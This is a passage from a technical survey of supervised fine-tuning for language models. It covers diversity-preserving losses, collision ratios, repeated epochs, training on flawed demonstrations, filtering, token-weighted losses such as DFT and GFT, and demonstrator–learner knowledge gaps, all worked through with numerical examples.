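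For a random demonstrator, they analyse a learner that copies the observed action frequencies in states it has seen and picks actions at random elsewhere. Minimising the logarithmic loss produces this copying. The observed frequencies are noisy, but the noise cancels across samples, so the bound on the average lost reward grows only by a factor of log N. With three demonstrations, each AA or BB, the learner writes AA half the time on average, as the demonstrator does. But a developer trains on one sample, and in a quarter of samples all three demonstrations are the same, so the learner never writes the other answer. This is why Foster and colleagues' bound, which must hold for nearly every sample, shrinks more slowly when the reward depends on the demonstrator's random choices.

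For text, the number of states is too large to be useful. Llama 3's vocabulary allows more than 16 billion two-token prefixes, so a few tokens into a response, a model is nearly always on a prefix that no demonstration contains. A learner that could only copy demonstrations would have to guess from there. Language models can continue sensibly because they generalise from similar prefixes, which the theory does not account for.

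### Losses meant to keep output varied

Developers often want varied output from a fine-tuned model. Reinforcement learning needs different attempts to compare, and users who sample many answers gain little if the answers are all the same. Several groups argue that fine-tuning with cross-entropy, the usual loss, removes too much of this variety, and have designed replacements.

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts with the effect of one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss. The step raises the logit of the demonstrated token and lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to its probability. If a demonstration continues "I like" with "coffee", the step makes "tea" less likely, although "tea" is just as plausible. If four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the demonstration contains the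 third, their logits change by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1.

Their method, GEM, calculates the reductions using a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, made by raising each probability to the power 1/β and rescaling. With β at 0.7, the value they used, the changes are −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06. More of the reduction falls on the most likely outputs, which protects less likely alternatives.

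With unlimited data, GEM's optimum is proportional to p(y)^β at each token, so it is flatter than the demonstrator's distribution. If the demonstrator chooses between two tokens 90% and 10% of the time, the learner chooses them 82% and 18% of the time, as would an exact copy of the demonstrator sampled at a temperature of 1.43. With a single demonstration, GEM's optimum is still certainty, because the changes stop only when the demonstrated token has all the probability, but GEM gets there more slowly. In the earlier example, BB would still have a probability of 0.6% after 500 steps, instead of 0.1%.

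Li and colleagues fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on chat data for three passes through the dataset. The entropy of its output was 0.42 with cross-entropy and 0.76 with GEM. GEM raised the share of programming problems solved at least once in 100 attempts from 75.5% to 82.5%, while accuracy on direct generation was almost the same (32.7% and 32.6%). The model also lost less of its earlier ability with GEM, as its average score on six general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points instead of 1.5. The extra variety was useful, but the comparison doesn't show that 0.42 was lower than the entropy of the models that wrote the demonstrations.

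In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) object that GEM encourages variety everywhere, including at tokens where only one choice is right. They keep cross-entropy and add a penalty of (p − ½)², where p is the probability of the demonstrated token. The penalty applies only where the model's two most likely tokens together have an unusually low probability, which is about 30% of positions in their main setting. For a single demonstration, the combined loss −log p + (p − ½)² still falls until p = 1, so this method also slows memorisation but doesn't change where it ends.

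Self-BLEU measures the overlap between a model's responses, so a lower score means more variety. On a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the score fell from 43.1 with cross-entropy to 35.6 with the penalty, but accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks also fell slightly, from 22.3% to 22.0%. The penalty improved accuracy only after reinforcement learning, when the model trained with it reached 37.7% and the cross-entropy model reached 35.7%. A larger Qwen model gained 1.2 points. The Llama result is fragile, because applying the penalty to 20% or 50% of positions instead of 30% reduced the gain to less than 0.1 points.

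*Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents CurioSFT, which uses the model itself as a guide to which alternatives are reasonable. CurioSFT keeps a slowly updated copy of the model, raises the copy's temperature, and adds a loss that pulls the model towards the copy's predictions. The temperature rises most where the copy is already uncertain, often at words such as "wait" that open a new line of reasoning, and least at facts and numbers. On a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics solutions from DeepSeek-R1, CurioSFT raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 48.5% to 51.0%. After reinforcement learning, the gap was wider, at 58.7% against 53.7%.

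Wang and colleagues say that entropy collapses rapidly during ordinary fine-tuning, but in their results the ordinary fine-tuned model ended with entropy of 0.31 nats, about twice the starting model's 0.15. CurioSFT reached 0.43 and GEM 0.66. Higher entropy did not reliably mean better answers. GEM was less accurate than CurioSFT, and simply rewarding entropy raised it to 0.36 while accuracy fell to 48.1%.

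The results for GEM also conflict between papers. After reinforcement learning, models trained with GEM scored 2.5 points higher than those trained with cross-entropy in the CurioSFT experiments, but 0.5 and 3.0 points lower in those of Chen and colleagues. The experiments used different models and data, so the value of added variety probably depends on both.

### Measuring variety against the demonstrator

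Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, reject the idea that fine-tuning is inherently biased towards uniform output. They measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. This equals the sum of the squared response probabilities, 0.5 for the AA/BB demonstrator. The collision ratio is the learner's collision probability divided by the demonstrator's. A ratio above 1 means the learner's responses vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much.

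Let b be the bias, the difference between the learner's average probabilities over many training runs and the demonstrator's. For the choice of a token after a given prefix, the average excess in collision probability is then

variance + Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ p(y) b(y)

where the variance is the sum, over tokens, of how much each probability varies between runs. The variance and the squared bias always push towards repetition. The last term, which the paper calls alignment, can push either way.

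The formula also applies to whole responses. An unrestricted learner that copies its sample from the AA/BB demonstrator has no bias, because its errors towards AA and BB balance out. That leaves only the variance, which is 0.5 divided by the number of demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Average collision probability | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
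| 100 | 0.505 | 1.01 |

An untrained learner that writes AA, AB, BA and BB equally often errs in the opposite direction. Its variance is zero, its squared bias is 0.25 and its alignment term is −0.5, so the collision probability is 0.25 too low and the ratio is 0.5.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the learner's and demonstrator's collision probabilities (the chance that two independent responses match) differ by at most the square root of the forward KL. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, because the forward KL between pairs of independent responses is twice that between single responses. The learner from the earlier check has a forward KL of 0.1847 and a collision probability of 0.40, which differs from the demonstrator's by 0.10. The bound is 0.43.

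For long responses, the bound is useful only if the fit is extremely good. At 0.01 nats per token, it reaches 1 after 100 tokens and no longer rules anything out. Two distributions can also differ even when their collision probabilities match. A learner that writes AB half the time and BA the other half has the same collision probability as the demonstrator but never gives any of the demonstrator's answers.

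The first experiment trained 100 small transformers at each of 100 dataset sizes on artificial languages with known probabilities. Models that started from random weights produced output that was too varied with the least data and too repetitive at most larger sizes. In a different language, models that started with a strong preference for a few common tokens had an average collision ratio of about 4.5 after training on 500 sequences. Differences between runs were large enough to account for all of the excess.

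The second experiment fine-tuned four models on answers to the General Social Survey (GSS), the World Values Survey (WVS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES). Each prompt described a person's demographic group and asked one survey question, and the model replied with a letter. The third experiment used accepted solutions to programming problems from the CodeNet collection. Identical programs are rare, so the researchers replaced exact matches with a score for structural similarity. The table gives median collision ratios before and after fine-tuning on all the data.

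| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES | CodeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 | 0.74 → 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 | 0.84 → 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 | 1.64 → 0.97 |

On the surveys, the fine-tuned models also moved much closer to the actual distribution of answers. The median total variation distance fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The code results are weaker evidence because they count only programs that Python can parse, and before fine-tuning only 13.5% of one model's programs could be parsed.

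Training on a small dataset could move a model further from the right variety. Qwen3.5 2B began with almost the right variety on the GSS, but its ratio rose to 2.22 with little data before returning to 1 with more. With about 3,000 or more answers, all four models stayed within 10% of the right ratio on every survey. Three thousand answers is fewer than one per combination of question and group in the evaluation, so the models must have learned from similar prompts.

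### How far the two sides disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the fine-tuned model is compared with. Li and colleagues compare it with the pretrained model and with models trained with other losses, while Skobelev and colleagues compare it with the people it should imitate. Fine-tuning can make a model less varied than the pretrained model while bringing its variety closer to that of those people. For example, a pretrained model that answers in a dozen formats should become less varied as it learns the one format that the demonstrator uses.

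They do disagree about the cause. Li and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to cross-entropy itself, which keeps moving probability to the demonstrated token until nothing is left for the others. This is true of a sample with one response per prompt when training continues to the minimum. But Skobelev and colleagues are right that the optimum of the population loss has exactly the demonstrator's variety. Even so, by their own variance term, a flexible learner with few demonstrations should produce too much repetition, and it does in their experiments.

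It is unclear how far their recovery at 3,000 answers carries over to reasoning demonstrations. The surveys asked many groups the same few hundred questions, and each answer was a single letter. A worked solution can run to thousands of tokens, and solutions to other problems may give little information about the alternatives at a given point in it. To test this, researchers could sample a teacher many times on each problem, measure its collision probability under a suitable similarity score, and vary the number of responses per problem while keeping the total number of responses fixed.

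Even a model that matches the demonstrator perfectly might not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning. If the demonstrator nearly always solves a problem in one way, the model will too, and a flatter distribution may work better. CurioSFT and SED-SFT report gains after reinforcement learning, which is evidence that more variety can be useful, but not that cross-entropy failed to match the demonstrator.

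### Worse likelihood, better behaviour

Further training can improve a model's answers even after the held-out loss begins to rise, when the model is getting worse at matching the demonstrator. OpenAI found in 2022 that InstructGPT's held-out loss started to rise after one epoch, but further epochs improved both people's ratings of its answers and the scores from a model trained to predict such ratings. OpenAI trained for 16 epochs.

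Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a much larger effect with reasoning demonstrations. They gave every run the same number of updates and varied how many different demonstrations it used. The open model Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on three mathematics and science benchmarks after one epoch on 51,200 demonstrations, and 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600 of them. After the 32 epochs, the model had memorised its training data almost perfectly, and its held-out loss had risen substantially.

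Much of the improvement came from the model learning to end its responses. The next table gives results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. A response counts as finished if the model ended it before the limit of about 30,000 tokens.

| Epochs | Demonstrations | Responses finished | Correct, of all responses | Correct, of finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
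| 1 | 51,200 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

Accuracy among finished responses hardly changed, so the simplest explanation for most of the gain is that more responses reached an answer. Reasoning may also have improved somewhat, since a model that rarely finishes may mostly finish the easier questions, and the comparison could miss some improvement as a result.

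The held-out loss can easily fail to show a change like this. The end-of-text token is one token among thousands, so even a large improvement in predicting it is offset if the model gets slightly worse at predicting the teacher's exact wording everywhere else. On a benchmark that checks only the final answer, the exact wording matters little, but whether the model ends its response properly can matter a lot.

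Overconfidence can have a similar effect. Suppose the teacher chooses a good next step 70% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time. A learner that chooses the good step 99% of the time has an expected loss of 1.39, more than twice the 0.61 of an exact copy, but it makes fewer mistakes. This is consistent with the earlier bound on scores, because a large forward KL doesn't imply that the learner scores worse.

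Repetition raised the share of problems that Olmo3-7B could solve at least once in several attempts from 40% after one epoch to 74% after 32, again partly because more attempts finished. The smaller Qwen3-4B's average accuracy peaked at 29% after eight epochs and fell to 12% after 128. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping training when the model predicts nearly all its training tokens correctly, but Qwen3-4B's accuracy had already begun to decline by that point.

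A small dataset is still no better than a large one when a developer can repeat either one for several epochs. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 640 steps in three ways. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the model scored 48.0% after one epoch on 20,000 demonstrations and 61.7% after eight epochs on 2,500. It scored 66.0% after eight epochs on all 20,000, with eight times as many examples in each step. Training for 16 epochs instead of eight did no harm when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, declined as usual. When the learning rate was twice as high and never declined, performance eventually fell on most benchmarks, including the mathematics the model had trained on.

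## When some demonstrations are wrong

A model that perfectly matches its demonstrator also reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes. If the demonstrator is wrong one time in ten, the model is also wrong one time in ten when sampled at temperature 1. Collecting more demonstrations only brings a real model closer to that rate. To do better, developers have to change how they sample, which demonstrations they use, or the loss.

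### Random and systematic errors

A lower temperature can remove some errors, depending on how they are distributed. Random errors, such as slips in arithmetic, are spread over many wrong answers, while systematic errors, such as those from a common misconception, are concentrated on one. The next table gives the share of wrong answers from learners that each copy one of four demonstrators exactly. Each answer is a single token.

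| Demonstrator | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time; errors spread evenly over 20 answers | 10% | 0.06% | 0% |
| Right 90% of the time; always the same error | 10% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Right 40% of the time; errors spread evenly over 20 answers | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Right 40% of the time; always the same error | 60% | 69% | 100% |

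A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling. In the third row, the right answer's 0.4 becomes 0.16, while the twenty wrong answers, at 0.03 each, shrink to a total of 0.018. In the last row, the most common answer is wrong, so lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to give that wrong answer.

A demonstrator that always answers nine questions correctly and always makes the same mistake on a tenth is right 90% of the time overall. A learner trained on its answers will still get the tenth question wrong at every sampling temperature.

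Temperature also acts on tokens, and the most likely token may not lead to the most likely answer. Suppose a demonstrator answers correctly 60% of the time, using three equally common openings, and incorrectly 40% of the time, always with the same opening. The wrong answer's opening is then the most likely first token, so a learner that always picks the most likely token is always wrong. Sampling at temperature 0.5 instead of 1 raises the error rate from 40% to 57%. Sampling many responses at temperature 1 and taking the most common final answer avoids this problem but takes more computation.

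### Outperforming the demonstrators

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies when a model can earn a higher average reward than every expert who produced its training data. The analysis assumes that each expert is equally likely to answer any given prompt, and that the model has unlimited data and can represent any distribution. The model therefore learns the average of the experts' distributions. At temperature 1, its reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's. But if always choosing the model's most likely answer beats the best expert, then so does sampling at any sufficiently low temperature.

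They prove that this happens when experts have different areas of knowledge and guess at random elsewhere. Suppose each of ten experts knows the answers to a different tenth of the questions, and every question has ten possible answers. Each expert is right 19% of the time, including lucky guesses. On any question, the experts' average distribution gives the right answer a probability of 0.19 and each wrong answer 0.09, so the most likely answer is always right.

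To test the theory, they trained transformers with 50 million parameters on records of online chess games. The models saw only the text of the moves and the result, not the board or the players' ratings. One model trained on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not outperform the best players in its training data.

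Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that low temperature removes occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its data, and they found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating cap rose. However, the first two models reached about the same rating despite their different caps, so the limit could also come from using a small model that isn't given the board position.

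In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with invented facts, which a pretrained model could not already know. They simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts and made independent errors on the rest, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely token. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to the experts'.

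A majority vote will not remove misconceptions that experts share. The model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, and each writes 80% of the text in their own field. A model that perfectly matches their combined text is right 78% of the time in either field, even at temperature 1, while each expert averages 60% across the two. Abreu and colleagues found this effect in simulations where each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own areas.

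### Reasoning demonstrations with wrong answers

Several groups have fine-tuned models on worked solutions that end in a wrong answer. A model that reproduced this data exactly would get every training problem wrong, but the fine-tuned models often improved almost as much as models trained on correct solutions.

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen3 model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They trained one set of models on the 22,222 solutions with correct answers and another on the 25,778 with wrong answers. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct answers, and 94.7% of their gain over the original models. On the training problems, wrong solutions raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base by 21.5 percentage points, compared with 23.3 for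 correct ones.

This is possible because most of a wrong solution can be right. Suppose every demonstration has ten steps, with one mistake at a random position. A learner that matches the demonstrations exactly always makes a mistake, since it gets the tenth step wrong whenever the first nine are right. But a learner that does not keep track of earlier mistakes learns only that each step is right 90% of the time. It gets all ten steps right 35% of the time when sampled at temperature 1, and every time if it always picks the most likely step. This second learner does better because it fails to match the distribution of whole responses.

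In an earlier study, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) separated errors in content from damage to the structure of the reasoning. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on 4,618 correct solutions, on altered versions of them, and on a similar number of solutions with wrong answers. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

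| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |

Training on wrong answers reduced the gain by about a quarter. Most of that difference came from AIME 2024, where accuracy fell from 40% to 30%, or three of the competition's 30 problems.

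The results for corrupted digits follow the pattern of random errors. If 70% of digits are random, the original digit still appears 37% of the time, because a random replacement is sometimes the same digit. Each other digit appears only 7% of the time, so the right digit remains the most likely. When all digits are random, every digit is equally likely, so the demonstrations contain no information about which is right. The model trained on that data lost nearly all its accuracy, so the digits did affect what it learned.

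More serious errors do more harm. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a larger Gemma model write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these in different proportions with the larger model's solutions that reached correct answers, then trained the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on each mixture. The smaller model's best accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were. Before this training, it scored 12% without worked examples in its prompt.

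The larger model's solutions were more useful when it simply got a problem wrong. Training on them gave a score of 19%, compared with 17% for correct solutions written by people. Chandra and colleagues suggest that text from a related model is easier to learn from because it resembles the learner's own output. Having the larger model paraphrase the human solutions raised the score from 17% to 20%, which is consistent with this explanation.

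Correctness mattered much more on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver must combine given numbers to reach an exact target. The same small model reached 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones. A nearly correct sequence of operations still misses the target, and the small model had almost no ability on this task before training.

Wrong solutions can also help when correct ones are scarce. Yu and colleagues added five times as many wrong solutions to a set of 512 correct ones and raised a small model's accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%. But both runs went through their data 15 times, so the model also got six times as much training with the larger dataset. The comparison doesn't show whether the wrong solutions helped more than extra passes over the correct ones would have.

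### Filtering and weighting demonstrations

Filtering changes the distribution that training matches. If a filter accepts response y with probability a(y), the accepted responses follow the demonstrator's distribution conditional on acceptance:

p(y | accepted) = p(y) a(y) / Σ p(y′) a(y′)

where the sum runs over all possible responses y′. Suppose the demonstrator is right 90% of the time, and the filter accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. Wrong answers then make up 0.02/0.92, or 2.2%, of the accepted demonstrations. A perfect filter removes systematic errors too, even when they are more common than the right answer. It can't supply a right answer that the demonstrator never gives, however, and a prompt with no accepted responses drops out of the data.

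The same filter works less well with a worse demonstrator. If only 10% of the answers are right, 64% of the answers the filter accepts are wrong. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) found a similar problem with a model that learned to score demonstrations. When most demonstrators were poor, only 43–78% of the demonstrations the model classified as good were good, although a second stage of training corrected many of these errors.

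A filter that checks only the final answer can accept faulty reasoning. In a counting problem described by Chandra and colleagues, a model counted some cases twice but still got the right total. They read ten of the larger Gemma model's solutions with correct answers and judged four to be fundamentally flawed. Of ten with wrong answers, they judged six to have only minor problems. Training only on valid reasoning doesn't fully prevent these faults. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained a model this way, yet on the hardest problems 31.6% of its correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those invalid solutions passed every check of syntax and arithmetic.

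It is less clear how much valid reasoning steps help a model get the answer right. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) fine-tuned small models on correct answers with correct reasoning, incorrect reasoning, or no reasoning. Training with incorrect reasoning gave the most accurate answers on one question-answering dataset, correct reasoning on another, and no reasoning on a third.

Filtering also changes the mix of prompts. If the demonstrator is right on 90% of attempts at an easy problem and 10% of attempts at a hard one, keeping every correct attempt gives nine times as many demonstrations of the easy problem. As with averaging the loss by length, the imbalance matters mainly when the learner can't fit both problems, because it will then fit the easy one better. Keeping the same number of responses per problem prevents the imbalance.

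A developer can also keep every demonstration and weight each response y by w(y). With fixed weights, the optimum is proportional to p(y) × w(y). Filtering is the case where every weight is 0 or 1. Weights of exp(R(y)/β) give the optimum already described for reinforcement learning with a reverse-KL penalty, with the demonstrator as the reference model.

### The loss gradient as a policy gradient

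Some recent methods use weights that depend on the learner. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) justifies one such method by rewriting the gradient of the ordinary loss in the form used in reinforcement learning.

A training step on a demonstration y* moves the parameters in the direction of ∇ log q(y*), the change that most rapidly raises its log-probability. This can be written as an average over the learner's own responses:

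∇ log q(y*) = Σ q(y) × (1[y = y*] / q(y)) × ∇ log q(y)

Here 1[y = y*] is 1 if the response is the demonstration and 0 otherwise. Only one term of the sum is nonzero, and in that term q(y) cancels. In reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, which raises the average reward R, is

Σ q(y) × R(y) × ∇ log q(y)

Supervised fine-tuning therefore has the form of a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly, multiplied by a weight of 1/q(y).

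Wu and colleagues conclude that this weight is a flaw. They argue that it makes training unstable and causes overfitting because it is very large when the learner assigns a demonstration a low probability. The identity is correct, but this conclusion does not follow from it. A learner that assigns a demonstration a probability of 0.001 would produce it on average once in a thousand samples, and the weight of 1,000 exactly compensates for that rarity. Fine-tuning does not need to sample the demonstration, because it is already in the data. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits raises the demonstrated token's logit by one minus its probability, which is never more than 1.

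The weight also makes training match the demonstrator. Averaged over all demonstrations, the weighted reward for a response is p(y)/q(y), which is above 1 for responses the learner writes less often than the demonstrator and below 1 for those it writes more often. When the learner matches the demonstrator, the ratio is 1 for every response and the average gradient is zero. Without the weight, the reward would be p(y), and the learner would maximise it by always writing the demonstrator's most common response.

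### Smaller updates on improbable tokens

Wu and colleagues' method, DFT (dynamic fine-tuning), multiplies each token's loss by the learner's current probability for that token, treating this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. This is equivalent to replacing the loss −log q with −q, where q is now the probability of a single token. With unlimited data, a flexible learner minimises that loss by choosing the demonstrator's most common token at each prefix. DFT therefore trains the learner towards the behaviour that ordinary training would give with sampling at near-zero temperature. This removes random errors, but when the demonstrator's most common token is itself an error, the learner is trained to make that error every time.

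Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, accept the same diagnosis but reduce fewer updates. Their rule multiplies the update by the token's probability only when that probability is below a threshold, which worked best at about 0.7 in their tests. The next table shows how much a step of size 1 raises the demonstrated token's logit under each rule.

| Learner's probability for the token | Ordinary loss | DFT | GFT's rule with a threshold of 0.7 |
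|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

DFT gave large gains in mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained models on 100,000 worked solutions and averaged their accuracy on five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 31.6% with DFT. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.0% to 6.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 11.0% with DFT. Wu and colleagues sampled all answers at temperature 1, which favours a method that concentrates probability during training. Repeating the comparison at a low temperature would show how much of DFT's advantage remains.

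Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, provide evidence that improbable tokens were the problem in this kind of data. They kept the ordinary loss but ignored every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.2. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this raised average accuracy from 17.0% to 32.0%, close to the 32.8% they got with the loss −q. The model already predicted mathematics well, so many of the tokens to which it gave low probability may have been mistakes or arbitrary choices of wording.

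In other data, the learner needs to learn the improbable tokens. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on factual questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Li, Qiu and colleagues compared the loss −q with the ordinary loss on tasks that differed in the average probability that models gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning. The loss −q did better in mathematics, where this average was about 0.8. The two losses performed about equally on medical questions, where it was about 0.5. The ordinary loss did better on puzzles about words drawn with text characters, where it was about 0.01.

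Even within mathematics, which loss works better depends on the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues compared the losses on three sets of solutions, averaging 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. The loss −q did better on the shortest solutions, but its accuracy dropped sharply on the longest, where the ordinary loss continued to improve. Long solutions often contain words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which introduce a check or a new approach and may be improbable to a model that hasn't learned to reason this way. After training on the longest solutions, two models trained with −q wrote more than 20,000 tokens on average, against about 13,000–14,000 with the ordinary loss, possibly because they hadn't learned when to stop. The comparison doesn't isolate length, because the solutions came from different sources and Yu and colleagues didn't tune the training settings separately for each loss.

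Group fine-tuning (GFT) adds information about which responses are good. For each problem, it collects eight responses: one demonstration, three from a larger teacher model, and four from the learner. It gives each response a reward, then computes a score by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If six responses earn 1 and two earn 0, the scores are 0.58 and −1.73, so training makes the six more likely and the two less likely. Training can therefore strongly correct a confident mistake, which it could not do with the demonstrations alone.

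Gan and colleagues tested the two parts of GFT separately on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Method | AMC 2023 | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.3% | 60.7% | 24.6% |
| Smaller updates on improbable tokens only | 35.8% | 63.9% | 26.6% |
| Group rewards only | 42.8% | 66.0% | 27.8% |
| Both | 46.1% | 70.5% | 30.5% |

Group rewards helped more than smaller updates on all three benchmarks, though they also gave the learner a wider range of responses to train on. Gan and colleagues' results for another model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, show the risk of relying on the learner's probabilities alone. DFT scored below the original model on five of six benchmarks and below ordinary fine-tuning on five of six, while GFT improved on the original model on all six. GFT's rewards can separate right answers from wrong ones, whereas a low token probability may mean either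 that the token is a mistake or that the learner has yet to learn it.

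## When the demonstrator knows or can do what the learner cannot

Even a demonstrator who is always right can teach a learner to give wrong answers, if the right answers depend on knowledge or abilities the learner lacks. Researchers sometimes call such demonstrations off-policy. But the term can also mean that the writer was not the expert whose behaviour the developer wants, or only that someone other than the learner wrote the responses, which is true of all ordinary fine-tuning.

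Training matches the learner to the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator is not the expert. If the expert would answer AA 90% of the time and BB 10%, an exact copy of the AA/BB demonstrator is 0.40 away from the expert in total variation distance. Weighting each demonstration by the expert's probability divided by the demonstrator's, which is 1.8 for AA and 0.2 for BB, makes the expert's distribution the optimum. Developers seldom know the expert's probabilities, so they use filters and quality scores instead. But weighting can't supply knowledge the learner lacks, because the demonstrations may already be exactly what the expert would write.

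### The hidden coin

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and asks how it landed. The demonstrator sees the coin and always answers correctly, but the learner is given only the question. The same prompt is followed by "heads" in half the demonstrations and "tails" in the other half, so the learner with the lowest loss gives each answer half the time. This learner matches the distribution of the text exactly, with a forward KL of zero, but only half its answers are correct.

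The demonstrator sees the result of the coin toss and the learner does not, so the premise that both see the same context fails. Training therefore matches the demonstrator's behaviour averaged over both outcomes. The bound on average scores assumes that the score depends only on the prompt and the response, so it no longer applies when the score also depends on the toss.

The mismatch appears when we compare the joint distributions of coin and answer. The demonstrator produces heads with "heads" half the time and tails with "tails" the other half, while the learner produces all four combinations equally often. The forward KL between these distributions is log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the lowest value any learner can reach without seeing the coin. In general, this minimum is the mutual information between the hidden fact and the demonstrator's response, given the prompt. It measures how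 much knowing the hidden fact would improve predictions of that response.

More demonstrations or a larger model would not help, and neither would filtering, since every demonstration is already correct. Lowering the temperature would not help because a learner that always answers "heads" is also right only half the time. The honest answer would be "I can't see the coin", but the demonstrator never writes that, so a learner that gave this answer 10% of the time would have a loss 0.11 nats higher than one that always guessed.

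*Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) gives the example of a person who has more common sense than the model and so asks fewer questions than the model needs to. A model trained on that person's text asks just as few and guesses at what it doesn't know. If the person knows less than the model, the trained model is underconfident instead.

Sometimes the knowledge gap closes as a conversation or task goes on. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study problems in which the history gradually reveals what the expert knew from the start, so the learner can imitate the expert better later. But to benefit, the learner has to draw the right conclusions from a history that includes its own guesses.

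### Treating a guess as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how a learner can draw the wrong conclusions from an expert who knows more than it does. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The learner trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert knew. When it acts for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the opened box held the prize in every demonstration, but half the time it finds the frog.

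The prediction would be correct if the expert had opened the box. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prize is in box 1, given that the expert opened box 1, is

(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there, so the choice is evidence of where the prize is. The learner is equally likely to open box 1 wherever the prize is, so for its own choice the calculation is

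(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

The calculation for the expert conditions on the action, treating it as an observation. For the learner, the action is an intervention, written do(action) in research on causality. The learner can still learn from the effects of its action, for instance by looking inside the box, but a choice made without knowing the hidden fact gives no information about it.

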